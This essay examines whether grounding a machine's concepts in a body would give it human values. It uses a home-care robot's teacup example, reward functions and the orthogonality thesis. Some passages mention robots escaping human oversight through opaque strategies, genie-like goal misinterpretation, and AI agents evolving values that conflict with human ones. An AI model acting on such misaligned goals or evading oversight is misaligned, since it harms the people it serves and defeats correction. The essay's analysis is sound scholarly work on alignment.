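# Embodiment and human values: the objection that grounded concepts do not tell a machine how much things matter to people

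## What does it mean to ground a machine's concepts in a body?

An embodied AI system has a body, usually a robot's, and learns by perceiving and acting in the physical world. The best-known AI systems instead learn from very large collections of text, images and video made by people. Some researchers in robotics, neuroscience and philosophy think that these systems use words without understanding them, and that a body would connect the words to their meanings. Some of them also expect a machine that came to understand the world through a body, as people do, to grasp what matters to people too. The objection to this further claim is that a body can determine what a machine's concepts refer to without determining how much weight the machine gives those things when it chooses what to do.

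Suppose a home-care robot sees a chipped teacup and a new tablet computer fall from a table, and can catch only one. The teacup is a keepsake from the owner's late husband. The robot understands cups, gravity and breakage perfectly, so it recognises both objects and correctly predicts how each will land and how badly it will be damaged. To choose which one to catch, it also needs evaluative weight, which is how much a thing counts for or against an action when an agent chooses.

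### The symbol grounding problem

Grounding means connecting a word or concept to what it stands for through perception and action, not only through other words. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of why a machine might need it. Harnad, a psychologist, was arguing against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, in which explicit rules combine and rearrange arbitrary tokens based only on their shape. People can interpret such tokens as standing for horses or numbers, but Harnad objected that the people supply this interpretation, which makes the system's meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

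Harnad illustrates the problem with a Chinese dictionary that gives its definitions in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word, finds more characters, looks those up too, and never learns what any of them mean. A learner who already has a first language might just manage to learn Chinese this way, as cryptologists manage to decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and a knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language, and he added in a footnote that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. The footnote comes close to describing how a language model learns from text, which helps to explain why a problem posed for the programs of the 1980s is still discussed.

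Harnad proposed getting off this merry-go-round by tying a basic set of symbols to the senses. The system first forms "iconic representations", analogue copies of what objects project onto its sensory surfaces, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina. By comparing these, it can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. To recognise something as a horse, it needs "categorical representations", which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn those features from examples and feedback. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, the system can combine them to ground a new symbol, "zebra", as a horse with stripes, and someone who had never seen a zebra could pick one out from that description.

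In a later blog note, *“Body Awareness”?*, Harnad applied the scheme to robots and language models. A robot has to ground only some minimal set of words directly and can get the meanings of all the others from definitions, but grounding must start with the senses. Harnad thinks that starting with a language model's individual words and connecting them to objects in the world would not ground the model.

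To pass the test for grounding, a machine must be a real symbol system and must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the objects and states of affairs to which its symbols refer. The home-care robot would do well on this test. It could even acquire "keepsake" by the zebra method, as an object that someone keeps in memory of a person, and then correctly classify the teacup as a keepsake and the tablet as something else. But nothing in the procedure assigns any importance to being a keepsake. Harnad lists six things that people can do with the objects around them, including manipulating them and responding to descriptions of them, but the list does not include preferring one object to another. The omission is not a mistake, because Harnad was asking where meaning comes from.

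Grounding a machine's concepts in a body is meant to give them reference, the relation between a word or concept and the thing it picks out. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) describes Harnad's version of symbol grounding as focused on physical reference. The paper uses the term for a broader question, though still one about meaning, of how an artificial agent's symbols could be about anything at all without relying on human interpreters.

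Whether reference requires a body is disputed. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish what makes a representation "hook onto" something in the world from the links between a concept and sensory and motor representations inside the same system. The concept "football" might be linked to the movement of kicking and the sight of a pitch, but they point out that such links don't explain how the concept refers to an actual football. They argue that certain language models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, already have the right causal and historical relations to the world, and that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If they are right, the case for giving machines bodies has to rest on something besides reference, and its advocates do offer other reasons.

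### Bodies that act and bodies that have needs

A factory robot arm and a hungry dog both have bodies, but in different senses. The arm has sensorimotor embodiment, meaning that it perceives and acts on the physical world through sensors and effectors. The dog has this too, but it also has regulatory embodiment, meaning that it must keep internal states, such as its energy reserves and temperature, within limits to stay alive. Homeostasis is the biological term for keeping such states close to the values at which the body works. A robot would have regulatory embodiment if it had to keep, say, its charge and heat within limits to go on working. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, make much the same distinction, using the terms "external" and "internal" embodiment, and observe that AI research has concentrated on the external side.

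An agent that acts can learn a world model, an internal model of the states of its surroundings and of how its actions change them. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the idea to two components. The first is the relevant states of the environment, which the agent cannot observe directly and has to infer. The second is a transition model, which predicts how those states will change depending on what the agent does. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to pass a cup and to be careful because it is fragile. To do this, the robot needs to work out where the cup is, whether it is within reach, how it behaves in the hand, how to grip it without breaking it and what the speaker intends. It also needs to anticipate the physical, social and emotional consequences of damage.

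Those emotional consequences go well beyond what the home-care robot has learned about cups, gravity and breakage. A full world model of the kind Pezzulo and colleagues want would predict that the owner will grieve over the teacup but only be annoyed about the tablet. That prediction alone would not determine what the robot does, because a transition model forecasts the outcomes of each action and another part of the agent has to rank them.

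### What its advocates expect a body to do for values

The expectation that machines will first gain understanding and then values predates the current interest in world models. Quanta Magazine's December 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* called grasping humanlike concepts an essential first step toward teaching machines ethical concepts such as kindness. But the columnist also thought that a generally intelligent system's goals would probably have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing.

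The neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and several groups of co-authors have developed a biological version of this hope. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include the philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, compares generative AI with living organisms. Both rely on generative models, which are internal models that produce predictions. A language model acquires its generative model passively, whereas an organism acquires one while controlling the actions that keep it alive. Because the organism can intervene in the world, it constantly tests its predictions. Pezzulo and his colleagues argue that this is essential to "genuine understanding".

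The claim about grounding is a claim about understanding, and it refers to value in only one phrase. According to the paper's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), purposive interaction gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering" on which their later knowledge rests. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) write that organisms learn "what matters to them by sensing internal bodily states", and that their models of the world include what is good or bad for the organism. The value here is the organism's own good, and nothing in this part of the account extends it to the good of anyone else.

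Some doubt that organisms and language models differ so deeply. *Predictive Minds* (2023), which responds to the comparison in *Generating meaning*, argues that the distinction may mostly disappear in the near future as the feedback loop between a language model's actions and its observations tightens. If so, a body would be just one way to get what the loop provides, perhaps including a sense that things matter.

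Pezzulo and colleagues set out the fullest form of the hope in their July 2026 paper. Engineers who build robots now often start from a language model and attach vision and movement to it. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that human development runs in the opposite order, with a grounded world model first and language attached afterwards. A child has already handled objects by the time they learn the word "fragile", and can connect the word to that experience. Harnad insisted on the same order, but Pezzulo and colleagues extend it far beyond naming, to navigation, exploration, the regulation of the body and the understanding of other minds.

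The same paper makes two separate claims about values. The first is that regulating the body serves as a "core valuation mechanism". The brain anticipates what the body will need, and this produces signals that an outcome is good or bad, without anyone having to impose a reward from outside. This is an account of how an animal comes to weigh outcomes by their effects on its internal state. The second claim is that people pick up moral and social norms by living and learning with others, and that a robot that learned through continuous interaction with people might likewise form world models that it shared with them and that fitted human norms and values.

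The hope depends mostly on the second claim, as the 2025 essay shows. Pezzulo and colleagues compare training in human company with scaling up today's passive training and with letting robots learn for themselves by acting on their physical surroundings. They worry that a robot that learns for itself would leave people fewer opportunities for oversight, that its understanding of the world could remain opaque to them, and that it might devise impenetrable strategies for reaching its goals. Although they are committed advocates of embodied learning, they do not expect physical grounding alone to align a machine with anyone.

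They are also tentative about social training, which in 2025 they called largely unexplored, and they left open whether it is feasible. The 2026 paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows which aspects of biological learning are fundamental and which are by-products of evolution, and that active and passive learning might converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. It also does not settle whether designers can add care for others late or whether a machine needs an architecture closer to the human one from the start. In people, they note, such care depends on the systems that sense the body and produce feeling.

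Kadambi and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and a researcher at Google DeepMind, start from multimodal large language models, which take in images and sometimes sound or video as well as text. When their paper came out in the journal *Neuron*, the University of Southern California's announcement, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), presented it as a case for "better reasoning and greater safety". These two benefits have quite different kinds of support.

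There is at least a demonstration to support the claim that lacking a body limits a model's reasoning. A point-light display shows a human figure as about a dozen dots placed on the main joints, and even newborns respond to it as a person. Kadambi and colleagues showed one to several leading models, the latest of which were current in October 2025. An older model mistook it for a constellation. Newer models did much better, but all the models the researchers tried failed when the image was rotated by 20 degrees. It is an inference that the lack of a body caused this failure, and the researchers expect more training and better architectures to overcome limitations of this sort.

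They propose giving a machine internal variables, such as energy or thermal stress, that change over time and alter which actions are rewarding. They hypothesize that alignment and safety "could emerge from shared sensitivity to homeostatic variables", because in people sensing one's own body contributes to empathy and so to helping others. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'* quotes Kadambi calling the human body "a kind of built-in safety system". In the same release Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, argues that a machine that faces no internal consequences has no reason of its own to be wary of confident mistakes, resist manipulation or behave consistently. Those traits would be useful in a home-care robot, but a cautious, steady robot might still catch the tablet.

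The release adds that the internal variables need not copy biology and could track uncertainty, processing load or confidence. This stretches the idea, because a robot can keep working when it is unsure of something but not when its battery is flat, so a signal of uncertainty is not obviously a need. The tests the paper proposes stay closer to the biological model. In one, an agent has to keep its internal state stable by resting or finding food, even when that conflicts with its assigned task. In another, several agents share an environment where one agent's state affects another's, and success is measured by whether they help or share when one is in distress.

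The paper says that nobody had yet applied internal embodiment, in the biological sense, to a multimodal language model, so it had no results from such a system. In the falling teacup example, the proposal would require the owner's distress to affect the robot's own internal state somehow, and distress over the cup to affect it more strongly than distress over the tablet.

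## How does the objection run, step by step?

To catch the right object, a robot needs three things. It has to know what the objects are and what a fall will do to them, as the home-care robot does. It has to know how much each object matters to the people it serves, well enough to tell which loss the owner would mind more. It also has to be disposed to act on that knowledge, so that the owner's attachment to the cup affects where it reaches. The objection is that a machine could know what everything in the room is without knowing what its owner cares about, and that even a machine that knew both might not care itself. People usually have all three with their own friends and family, which may be why it seems natural to expect the same of a machine that understands its surroundings.

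### The premises

1. To choose between actions, an agent needs predictions of what each action will lead to, and weights that rank the results.
2. Grounding through perception and action gives an agent concepts that refer to things, and a world model that predicts how those things behave.
3. Two agents can share these concepts and predictions and still differ in what they know about how much the things matter to people.
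4. Two agents can know equally well how much things matter to people and still give those things different weights when they act.
5. Therefore grounding does not guarantee that an agent knows how much things matter to people, or that it acts on this knowledge if it has it.

The conclusion contains two claims. The informational version of the objection is that grounding does not tell an agent how much things matter to people. A robot can learn how heavy and how fragile cups are by lifting and dropping them, but a widow's cup from her late husband may be as heavy and as fragile as her cup from a supermarket. The cups differ in their history and in how she feels about them. These are also facts about the world, though, and a robot could learn them by asking her, or by noticing that she always washes one cup by hand. The informational version therefore becomes weaker as the robot's experience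 includes more of people's lives, and someone who wants to give machines bodies can answer much of it by adding people to the training.

The motivational version of the objection is that grounding does not make an agent act on what matters to people, even if the agent knows what that is. More knowledge does not solve this problem, because a robot that correctly predicts its owner's grief still needs to give that grief a weight when it chooses what to do.

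Both versions conclude only that understanding does not guarantee human-like weights. Someone could accept every premise and the conclusion, and still think that an upbringing among people would make such weights likely. Kadambi and colleagues, who present their proposal only as a hypothesis, might well hold this view. Experiments would be needed to find out how often human-like weights accompany understanding.

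### The teacup in numbers

Suppose that the robot catches the object it reaches for with probability 0.9, and that any object it doesn't catch breaks. One robot weights each loss by what it would mean to the owner, 10 for the cup and 3 for the tablet. Another robot has exactly the same world model but weights each loss by resale price, 2 for the chipped cup and 300 for the new tablet.

| Weights | Expected loss, reaching for the cup | Expected loss, reaching for the tablet | Choice |
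|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the owner (cup 10, tablet 3) | 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.0 | 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 10.3 | Cup |
| Resale price (cup 2, tablet 300) | 300 + 0.1 × 2 = 300.2 | 2 + 0.1 × 300 = 32 | Tablet |

The robots agree about everything that will happen, yet they try to catch different objects. Replacing 0.9 with any other probability would not change either choice, as long as it was the same for both objects. If the chances differ, knowledge of the physical world starts to matter. If the cup is further away, for example, the robot that uses the owner's losses should switch to the tablet once its chance of catching the cup falls below 0.27, since 0.27 × 10 equals 0.9 × 3. The resale robot would go for the tablet even if it was certain to catch the cup, unless its chance of catching the tablet was below one per cent. Better knowledge of physics helps each robot act on the weights it already has.

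Even if the resale robot learned all about the owner and could correctly predict which loss would hurt her more, it would still reach for the tablet as long as only prices entered the calculation, because 32 is less than 300.2. Giving her feelings some weight might not be enough either. If the robot adds k units of money for each point of loss to the owner, the cup counts for 2 + 10k and the tablet for 300 + 3k, so the robot reaches for the cup only when k is above about 42.6. With k set at 10, for example, it would still let the cup fall.

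### Where learning agents keep their weights

Computer scientists already separate predictions from weights when they describe learning agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, where the reward is a number that scores each step. In Zhu's (2026) *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, an environment e has a transition function, p(next state | state, action, e), which gives the probability of each possible next state, and a task g has a reward function, r_g(state, action). The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of r_g. Learning p, however accurately, does not determine r_g. The two home-care robots, for example, have the same p but different rewards. Zhu takes the reward as given, but a footnote calls reward design an important engineering problem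 and suggests that a robot's reward might draw on task success, speed, energy use or safety.

To extend this scheme to robots with different bodies, Zhu would add a variable for embodiment and let the robot's observations, available actions, dynamics and policy depend on it. Zhu does not list the reward among the things that depend on embodiment. A new body changes what a robot can perceive and do, and so which policy is best, but the task still determines what counts as success.

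A theorem about world models might seem to tie knowledge and goals more closely together. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that are given a goal, such as bringing about a series of states in order. They proved that any agent that performs close enough to optimally across a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They also gave an algorithm that recovers this model from the agent's choices, with an error that shrinks as the agent manages longer series of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that, like a household robot, can observe only part of their environment.

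Competence therefore requires knowledge, but that knowledge does not determine the goal. Richens and colleagues define the environment as a decision process without a reward function, and the same agent, with the same world model, pursues whatever goal it is given. They compare their algorithm with two older methods, and none of the three derives a goal from a world model alone. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and a policy. Their own algorithm derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

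Some advocates of embodiment would reply that a reward supplied from outside is the wrong kind of value. The hope in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) is that things will matter to an agent because of "the conditions under which it persists and acts in the world". Such an agent would get its weights from its own situation. But it would still need weights as well as predictions, and those weights would have to favour the teacup. If only its battery charge mattered to the robot, neither object would matter, and it would do best to keep its arm still to save power.

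Active inference, Karl Friston's theory of the brain, which Pezzulo and colleagues draw on, makes the separation harder to see. It treats both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it observes. The agent can revise its beliefs to fit the world, or act so that the world fits its predictions. It has "prior preferences" instead of a reward function, which are high probabilities that it assigns in advance to the observations it wants.

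In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, keep beliefs and preferences in different parts of the model. The agent's beliefs are its estimates of the hidden state of the world and of how the world works. Its preferences are probabilities over observations. An agent can believe it is in one state while preferring an observation it has not yet made, and the mismatch drives its choice of action. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether predictions alone could serve as both beliefs and preferences. But anyone who calls both of them predictions still has to treat them differently. If a robot prefers a whole cup, seeing the cup in pieces should change its belief about the cup but not its preference.

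The two formalisms can also be translated into each other. *Active inference* (2019) points out that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a prior preference, and vice versa. If we convert the robot's losses of 10 and 3 into preferences this way, the robot treats an outcome in which only the tablet breaks as e⁷, or about 1,100, times as probable as one in which only the cup breaks. The resale robot's odds overwhelmingly favor the outcome in which only the cup breaks, although both robots have the same beliefs about where the objects are and how they will fall.

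### Earlier statements of the motivational version

The motivational version of the objection is older than the current interest in embodied AI. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave it a general form as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A highly intelligent agent could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have enough memory for complicated goals, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

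If grounded concepts make an agent better at predicting and planning, they add to its intelligence in this sense, and the motivational version of the objection becomes a special case of the orthogonality thesis. The informational version is not a special case, because the thesis does not imply that a very intelligent agent would fail to learn what people treasure. Such an agent probably would learn it.

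The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire, but Bostrom argues that it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not address how easy a given goal would be to build in. This limits its use against advocates of embodiment, because even if a machine could have any goal, machines raised among people might still tend to end up with human goals. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a narrower thesis, closer to engineering, that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. One particular training method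 could still produce a narrow range. Bostrom also thinks that an agent's origins can make its motives predictable. An evolved alien would probably have motives related to food, air, temperature, injury and its offspring, and one from a social species might also care about cooperation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

A story about a genie illustrates the motivational version. Someone wishes for their values to be fulfilled. The genie understands the wish better than the person does, but grants it in whatever way suits the genie. Designers could try to avoid this by building a machine whose goal is to do what people really mean, but they would have to write that goal into the machine at the start, when it may not yet understand the instruction, and they could not rely on the understanding it will have later. A robot that learns through its body would face the same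 difficulty, because something has to guide its learning before it has any concept of a keepsake.

The difficulty is less severe if the machine understands the concepts first. Developers train language models to predict text before they train them on people's judgements of their answers, so the later training can build on concepts the model has already learned. Grounded concepts might help in the same way. It is easier to teach a robot to protect keepsakes if it can already recognise them, though someone still has to teach it.

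### Does value come from grounding?

The premises treat grounding and weights as separate, but Ma and Narayanan (2026) seem to deny this in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the capacity to learn from experience. They argue that motivation requires an agent to rank what it perceives as better or worse, and that a system that only manipulates symbols cannot do this. They conclude that "value must be derived from grounding to referents in the agent's environment". If so, a machine with well-grounded concepts should already have its weights.

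Their argument does show that weights need grounded concepts to be about anything, since an agent cannot prefer an unbroken cup unless something inside it keeps track of the cup. But both home-care robots refer to the same cup correctly, even though it is worth 10 to one and 2 to the other. Ma and Narayanan also observe that a purely predictive model does not rank its symbols as better or worse, which supports the objection.

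In Ma and Narayanan's own examples, the order comes from somewhere else. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. If that counts as grounding, then grounding can supply human weights, but only because people have put them into the training signal, and the model needs no body to receive them. Another is an imagined agent that roams the internet with instructions to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares the returns and does more of whatever pays best. If it were put in charge of the falling objects, it would have good reason to save the tablet. Ma and Narayanan also allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent, which is close to what the motivational version claims.

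### Can knowledge and values come apart at all?

Heylighen (2026) poses a more radical challenge in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that the orthogonality thesis fails for any intelligence that has to deal with the real world, because an agent without values could not decide what to think about.

The argument begins with the number of possibilities an agent faces. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, a chess player faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Everyday life has even more possibilities, since there is no limit to what could happen next. An agent that first built a complete and neutral model of its surroundings, and only then evaluated every course of action, would never act. This is a form of the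 frame problem in AI.

An agent can act only if it ignores nearly all the possibilities, and Heylighen holds that its values determine which ones it ignores. Animals have inherited mechanisms that rule out bad actions before they do harm. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it will cause illness, and Heylighen thinks the two cannot be separated. Language models narrow the possibilities differently, by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. Because the people who wrote the texts mostly shared ordinary moral standards, a plausible continuation tends to be morally acceptable as well as accurate. Heylighen argues that such a model, if asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, will not suggest using people as raw material.

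Chess, however, is an awkward example for this argument because, as Ma and Narayanan point out, reinforcement learning has produced programs that play it better than any human. These programs cannot examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. They learn which moves are worth considering by training toward a single goal, winning, which has nothing to do with human morality. Heylighen could fairly reply that chess, unlike a household, is a closed and well-structured problem. But a harder problem only means that the agent needs a better filter, and that filter need not be human.

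Heylighen's other examples suggest that many different filters work. A bat hunting in the dark is very good at using echoes to sort its surroundings into insects to catch, obstacles to avoid and empty space. In the owner's living room, it would presumably class the teacup and the tablet together as obstacles. Heylighen concludes that intelligence needs "some in-built valuation mechanism", and then warns that AI agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently could evolve values that conflict with human ones. That warning makes sense only if an agent can be intelligent and have the wrong values. So the argument shows that an agent needs some values, which is consistent with the objection, because its premises already include weights and both home-care robots have them.

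Language models come closer to showing that knowledge can bring human values with it. But their values come from the people who wrote the training texts, and a robot that learned by handling cups would have no such writers to learn from. Human writing also contains both sets of weights in the teacup example, in letters about keepsakes and in price lists for used electronics. Heylighen accepts that a model's answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values. On the narrower question of bodies, Heylighen agrees with the objection that sensors and effectors would not by themselves give a robot the intrinsic values of a living thing, though they could in principle solve the symbol grounding problem.

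Heylighen is right that agents with different values would rarely end up with identical knowledge, because their values would direct their attention to different things. The teacup calculation leaves this out by giving its two robots identical world models. A small experiment by Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, shows the effect. They trained simulated agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. All the agents had the same kind of model and the same destination, and differed only in their preferences, which the researchers had to specify in advance. Agents with a preferred square for every step succeeded every time from the eighth attempt onwards, but they kept to one route and learned less about how the grid worked. Agents that preferred only the destination made more mistakes but eventually discovered all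 six routes.

In the owner's house, a robot that cared about resale prices would learn to read model numbers and spot scratched screens. It would have little reason to find out who gave her the cup, or to notice how she washes it. The assumption that both robots know the same things therefore overstates what the resale robot would know. Dropping it makes the informational version of the objection stronger, because a robot with the wrong weights may never collect the knowledge its designers hoped would correct those weights.

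## Does the gap between "is" and "ought" support the objection?

The resale robot could know everything about the teacup and still reach for the tablet. In a famous passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume claimed that no statement about what anyone ought to do follows from statements about what is the case. This claim about logic seems to explain the robot's choice, because everything the robot knows is about what is the case. Hume also made a separate claim about motives, and the two claims don't support the objection equally.

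### What Hume denied

The passage closes a section in which Hume argues that people do not discover the difference between right and wrong by reason alone. He uses "reason" to mean finding out what is true or false, either about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about matters of fact. Morality influences what people do, since a sense of injustice keeps them from some actions and a sense of obligation pushes them towards others. Hume claims that reason by itself never influences what anyone does. He concludes that moral rules are not conclusions of reason, because "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive".

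In this account, people can still use reason to learn that something they would want or fear exists, and to work out how to get what they want. Hume imagines a man who wrongly believes that a distant fruit is delicious and then chooses the wrong way of reaching it. Hume insists that reason has only these two errors to correct, one about the object and one about the means. The resale robot makes neither error. It hasn't mistaken the tablet for the keepsake, and it knows how to move its arm. If Hume is right, correcting the robot's beliefs will not send it towards the cup as long as it aims only to preserve resale value.

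At the end of the section, Hume complains that other moral writers begin with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to statements joined by "ought" and "ought not". He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who uses it should explain it and how it could follow from other relations that are entirely different from it.

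On the usual reading, the passage denies that anyone can validly deduce what ought to be from premises that are only about what is. This narrow claim still allows facts to matter a great deal to what people ought to do, and it allows anyone to add another premise. If the owner treasures the cup, and a robot ought to protect what its owner treasures, then the robot ought to protect the cup. That argument is valid because one of its premises already contains an "ought".

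### Two attempts to close the gap

In his 1960 paper "The Autonomy of Ethics", the logician Arthur Prior claimed that it is easy to deduce an "ought" from an "is". *Minding the Is-Ought Gap* discusses one of his examples. From the premise that tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is valid because a true statement stays true when "or" and any other statement are added to it.

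The example poses a dilemma. If the either-or statement counts as ethical, then an ethical conclusion has followed from a fact about tea. If it doesn't, it can serve as a factual premise. Combined with the premise that tea-drinking is not common in England, it entails the clearly ethical conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Defenders of the gap usually reply that the "ought" in the original argument is idle, because the argument stays valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "play the cello". In the argument with the either-or premise, the "ought" is not idle, but that premise already contains it. So neither argument goes from premises without an "ought" to a conclusion with one that isn't idle. *Minding the Is-Ought Gap* proposes two interpretations of the principle and proves that it is true on both.

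The trick would also be useless to a robot deciding what to do. To conclude from the either-or statement that the shooting ought to happen, the robot would have to learn that tea-drinking is not common in England. But then it would have lost its only reason for believing the either-or statement.

The philosopher John Searle offered a more serious counterexample. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, moves from a report of some words to a duty in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

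1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised Smith the money.
3. So Jones has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

The step from the words to the promise requires a fact about English and some facts about the situation, such as that both people are conscious and speak English, and that Jones is not joking, hypnotised or acting in a play. The promise leads to the obligation because, according to Searle, promising just is taking on an obligation. The last two steps are tautologies with the qualification "other things being equal", which means that nobody has an actual reason to think that the obligation has lapsed or that something else outweighs it. Searle argues that none of the added premises has to be evaluative. Anyone still suspicious of the qualification can move it into the conclusion,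 because "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement.

One objection is that the derivation relies on an unstated moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that this principle is true by definition, like the statement that triangles have three sides. He thinks it looks substantial only because people confuse it with the question of whether to have an institution of promising.

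Another objection is that an anthropologist studying a foreign people could go through the same five steps and mean only that Jones did what they call promising and that, by their rules, he ought to pay. Searle accepts that the steps can be read this way, but maintains that they are also valid when taken literally. Critics such as Antony Flew, in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, treat the difference between reporting on an institution and taking part in it as central. On this view, someone who says without reservation that Jones ought to pay has already accepted the rules of promising. Similarly, tournament rules imply that a chess player who deliberately touches a piece ought to move it, but they don't apply to someone dusting the board.

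Suppose the home-care robot once told its owner, "I promise to keep your husband's cup safe." It may not have made a promise, since Searle's conditions require both parties to be conscious. But even if it did, and every step of the derivation is valid, the robot could correctly conclude from those steps that it ought to catch the cup and still reach for the tablet instead. People who break promises usually know they made them. Closing the logical gap would give a machine a true belief about its duty, but the motivational version of the objection would apply to that belief too.

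### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

According to the Humean theory of motivation, the modern version of Hume's claim about motives, a belief moves an agent to act only if the agent also has a suitable desire. For example, the owner's belief that it is raining leads her to take an umbrella only because she wants to stay dry.

Defenders of the theory often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their "direction of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake and should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record because they should change to fit the world, while desires are like the list because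 they lead people to change the world. Michael Smith turned this into a claim about how the two states behave in a 1987 paper, "The Humean Theory of Motivation". A belief that a cup is whole tends to disappear when the agent sees it in pieces, whereas a desire that the cup be whole tends to persist and to dispose the agent to mend it.

The theory is independent of the logical gap. Someone could hold that nobody can deduce duties from facts, but that believing you have a duty is enough to move you to do it, without a separate desire. It is also possible to accept Searle's derivation and still think that Jones will pay only if he wants to keep his promises.

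The theory is also controversial. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that people who recognise that they will have a reason to do something later can be moved to prepare for it now, without any present desire that explains this. He pointed out that insisting they must have wanted to prepare may only be another way of saying that they were moved to do so.

The dispute matters less for robots than it seems to. An engineer could build a robot with no separate numbers for the cup and the tablet, in which classifying an object as a keepsake directly triggers a protective movement. A critic of Hume might say that a belief moves this robot. Smith would presumably say that the wiring is a desire, since it disposes the robot to keep keepsakes whole. In either case, a robot without the wiring could classify the same objects equally well, and learning to recognise keepsakes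 would not add the wiring.

### Facts about what people value

"The owner treasures the cup" is an "is" statement. It describes her state of mind, and it can be true or false in the same way as "the owner is tired". A burglar who planned to hold the cup for ransom would need to know it too, and could find it out just as the robot could. "Most people think that a robot should save keepsakes" is also an "is" statement, even though it contains the word "should", because it reports what people think, and an opinion poll could show that it was false.

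The gap between "is" and "ought" therefore does not stop a machine from learning what people value. When the robot notices that the owner always washes one cup by hand and concludes that she treasures it, it infers one fact from another. The inference is not a deduction, since she might only be worried about the glaze, but most of what people learn from experience is not deduced either. How well a machine can infer preferences from behaviour is a practical question, and Hume's passage has no bearing on it. Anyone who cites the gap to defend the informational version of the objection mistakes a fact about what the owner feels for a claim about what ought to be done.

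The gap does bear on what the robot ought to do with such facts. Its designers can't deduce the premise "a robot ought to protect what its owner treasures" from any amount of data about owners and what they treasure. They have to choose it, and they would probably want to qualify it, in case an owner treasured a stolen painting or a loaded gun. But logic doesn't prevent them from choosing it, and a robot that reasoned from it could reach the right conclusion about the cup. Whether the robot then acted on that conclusion would depend on how they had built it.

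### Could "good" work like "water"?

Grounding might seem to offer a way around the gap. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O; they didn't deduce it from the meaning of the word "water". People had already been referring to H₂O for thousands of years without knowing it, because it was what they drank, washed in and called "water". If "good" also refers to something in the world, a machine might come to refer to it the same way it comes to refer to water, by living among the people who use the word.

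*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) defends this view of "good". On Boyd's general theory, a word refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include people recognising the thing fairly accurately, at least in easy cases, passing on roughly true beliefs about it, and deferring to experts. Through them, the thing's properties regulate how people use the word. Speakers can still refer to something when they are badly wrong, as physicists who followed Newton referred to mass and energy despite serious mistakes about space and time.

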